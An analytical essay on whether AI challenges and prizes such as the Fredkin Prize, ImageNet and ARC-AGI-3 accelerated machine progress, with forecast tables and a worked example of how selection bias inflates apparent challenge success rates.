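Only three of the thirteen challenges have even roughly comparable scores from before and after. Chess programs improved no faster after the Fredkin Prize than before it. Programs scored near chance on Winograd schemas before the challenge and stayed there for seven years. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly right after the launch. The models tested in March were built before the games became public, so their scores serve as a baseline.

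Those early scores were so close to zero that they are weak evidence of how fast models had been improving, since a model can get much better at exploring a game and still finish almost nothing. Models were also improving quickly at most other things in 2026, so separating the challenge's effect from general progress would require a similar test that developers had not seen.

On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's score rose from 1.5% with Opus 4.8 to 30.2% with Opus 5, the company's first model developed after the format became public. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where it only tied with two other models that it had easily beaten, or would be expected to beat, on ARC-AGI-3. It recognised one Witness game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's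 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, while ARC Prize credits better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and the two tests may be scored differently, but the smaller gain on Witness is what one would expect if ARC-AGI-3 had sped up progress mainly on games like its own.

Ing Chang-ki's prize for Go programs ended in 2000, but the programs improved much faster from 2006, when a new search method appeared. If the prize had been driving progress, progress should have slowed after it ended.

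ImageNet has no scores from before the contest, but progress within it sped up in 2012, when AlexNet's improvement equaled about four years of progress at the previous year's pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* likewise puts the jump at less than ten years of progress. The rules were the same as in 2011, so the contest alone cannot explain the change.

### Whether newer challenges fall faster

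Of the seven challenges in the first table that became public before 2000, only draughts reached parity within ten years. Five of the six since 2010 did, with StarCraft as the exception. Some of this difference comes from how people choose and count challenges.

Newer tests often set an easier human standard. Chess programs had to beat a world champion, while ImageNet programs had to beat one annotator and ARC-AGI-3 programs the median member of the public. On many newer tests, programs also start closer to the human standard. When GLUE came out in 2018, the best program was within about 14 points of the human baseline, and programs closed the gap in little more than a year. Programs on ARC-AGI-3 started almost 100 points behind, yet caught up faster than those on GLUE.

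Average completion times for recent challenges are also misleadingly short, because the slow ones are not finished yet. Suppose half of all challenges always take five years and the other half take thirty. All of those set in 1990 would be finished by now, after an average of 17.5 years. Only the quick half of those set in 2018 would be finished, after an average of five. Comparing the two averages would wrongly suggest that machines had become more than three times faster at meeting challenges. A fair comparison has to include recent challenges that are still unmet, such as RoboCup's goal of beating the human football champions.

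I would still expect some of the difference to be real.

A developer can now run an existing general model on a new test the day the test appears, whereas Chinook's team had to spend years building a program that could play only draughts.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | by 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
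| A program will beat David Levy | 1968 | by 1978 | Deep Thought did in 1989 |
| People may be unable to beat table tennis robots | 1988 | by about 1993 | Some professionals still could in 2026 |
| A computer will beat people at Go | 1997 | in a century or more | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| ARC-AGI-3 will be saturated | July 2026 | by the end of 2026 | 99.9% in September, but 81.2% in December in the standard setup |

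Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player in Princeton, made the Go forecast. He told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer, but it took nineteen. He was judging by programs that a keen beginner could soon learn to beat, and the methods that later worked did not exist yet.

The ARC forecast did better. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, simply extended the trend in recent scores. That would have worked well in chess too. In 1978 programs were rated about 2000 and gaining 44 points a year. At that rate they would have reached Deep Blue's 2750 in 1995, two years early. But the method would have failed badly on Winograd schemas, where scores stayed flat until just before programs passed the test.

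Forecasts often become famous because they were wrong, so a list drawn up before the outcomes were known is a better guide to how well experts predict. In 2002 Jaap van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck published predictions of how strong programs would be in 2010 at more than a dozen games from the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for programs that Levy had founded. They correctly expected chess programs to be better than the world champion and programs for full-size Go to remain at amateur level. They also expected awari, draughts and Othello to be solved by then. Awari was solved the same year and draughts in 2007, but Othello was not solved until 2023. They were too optimistic about bridge, where they expected programs to reach grandmaster level. Overall, their predictions were good, and much more accurate than the famous one-line forecasts.

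### How selection inflates the success rate

Organisers prefer challenges that seem winnable, and people remember the ones that someone won. This selection can make challenges look very effective at speeding up improvement even if they have no effect.

Suppose there are 400 tasks at which people beat machines. Machines are close to solving 100 of them and will solve 60% of those within ten years. The other 300 are much harder, and machines will solve 10% of those in the same period. Organisers set challenges for 50 tasks from each group, and the challenges do not affect how fast machines improve. Historians later mention 80% of the challenges that machines met and 20% of those they did not.

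| | Number | Solved within ten years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 400 | 90 | 22.5% |
| Tasks with a challenge | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Challenges in the histories | 41 | 28 | 68% |

A reader of those histories would see machines succeed in about two-thirds of cases and might credit the challenges, even though they had no effect. Choosing easy tasks raises the rate from 22.5% to 35%, and selective memory raises it further to 68%.

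The same arithmetic can correct a success rate, given a guess about how selective the record is. Machines passed the ten-year test in six of the thirteen cases in the first table, or 46%. If met challenges were four times as likely as unmet ones to get into the table, as in the example, the seven failures represent 28, and the corrected rate is 6 out of 34, or 18%. The factor of four is invented, and the real correction is probably smaller because the table deliberately includes several failures. Calculating it would require a full list of abandoned prizes and forgotten benchmarks, which nobody has.

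The Computer Olympiad predictions aren't biased by which challenges people remember, because the games were chosen before the results were known. Programs have since overtaken the best human players at nearly all of those games, including Amazons and Lines of Action, neither of which ever had a famous match or a large prize.
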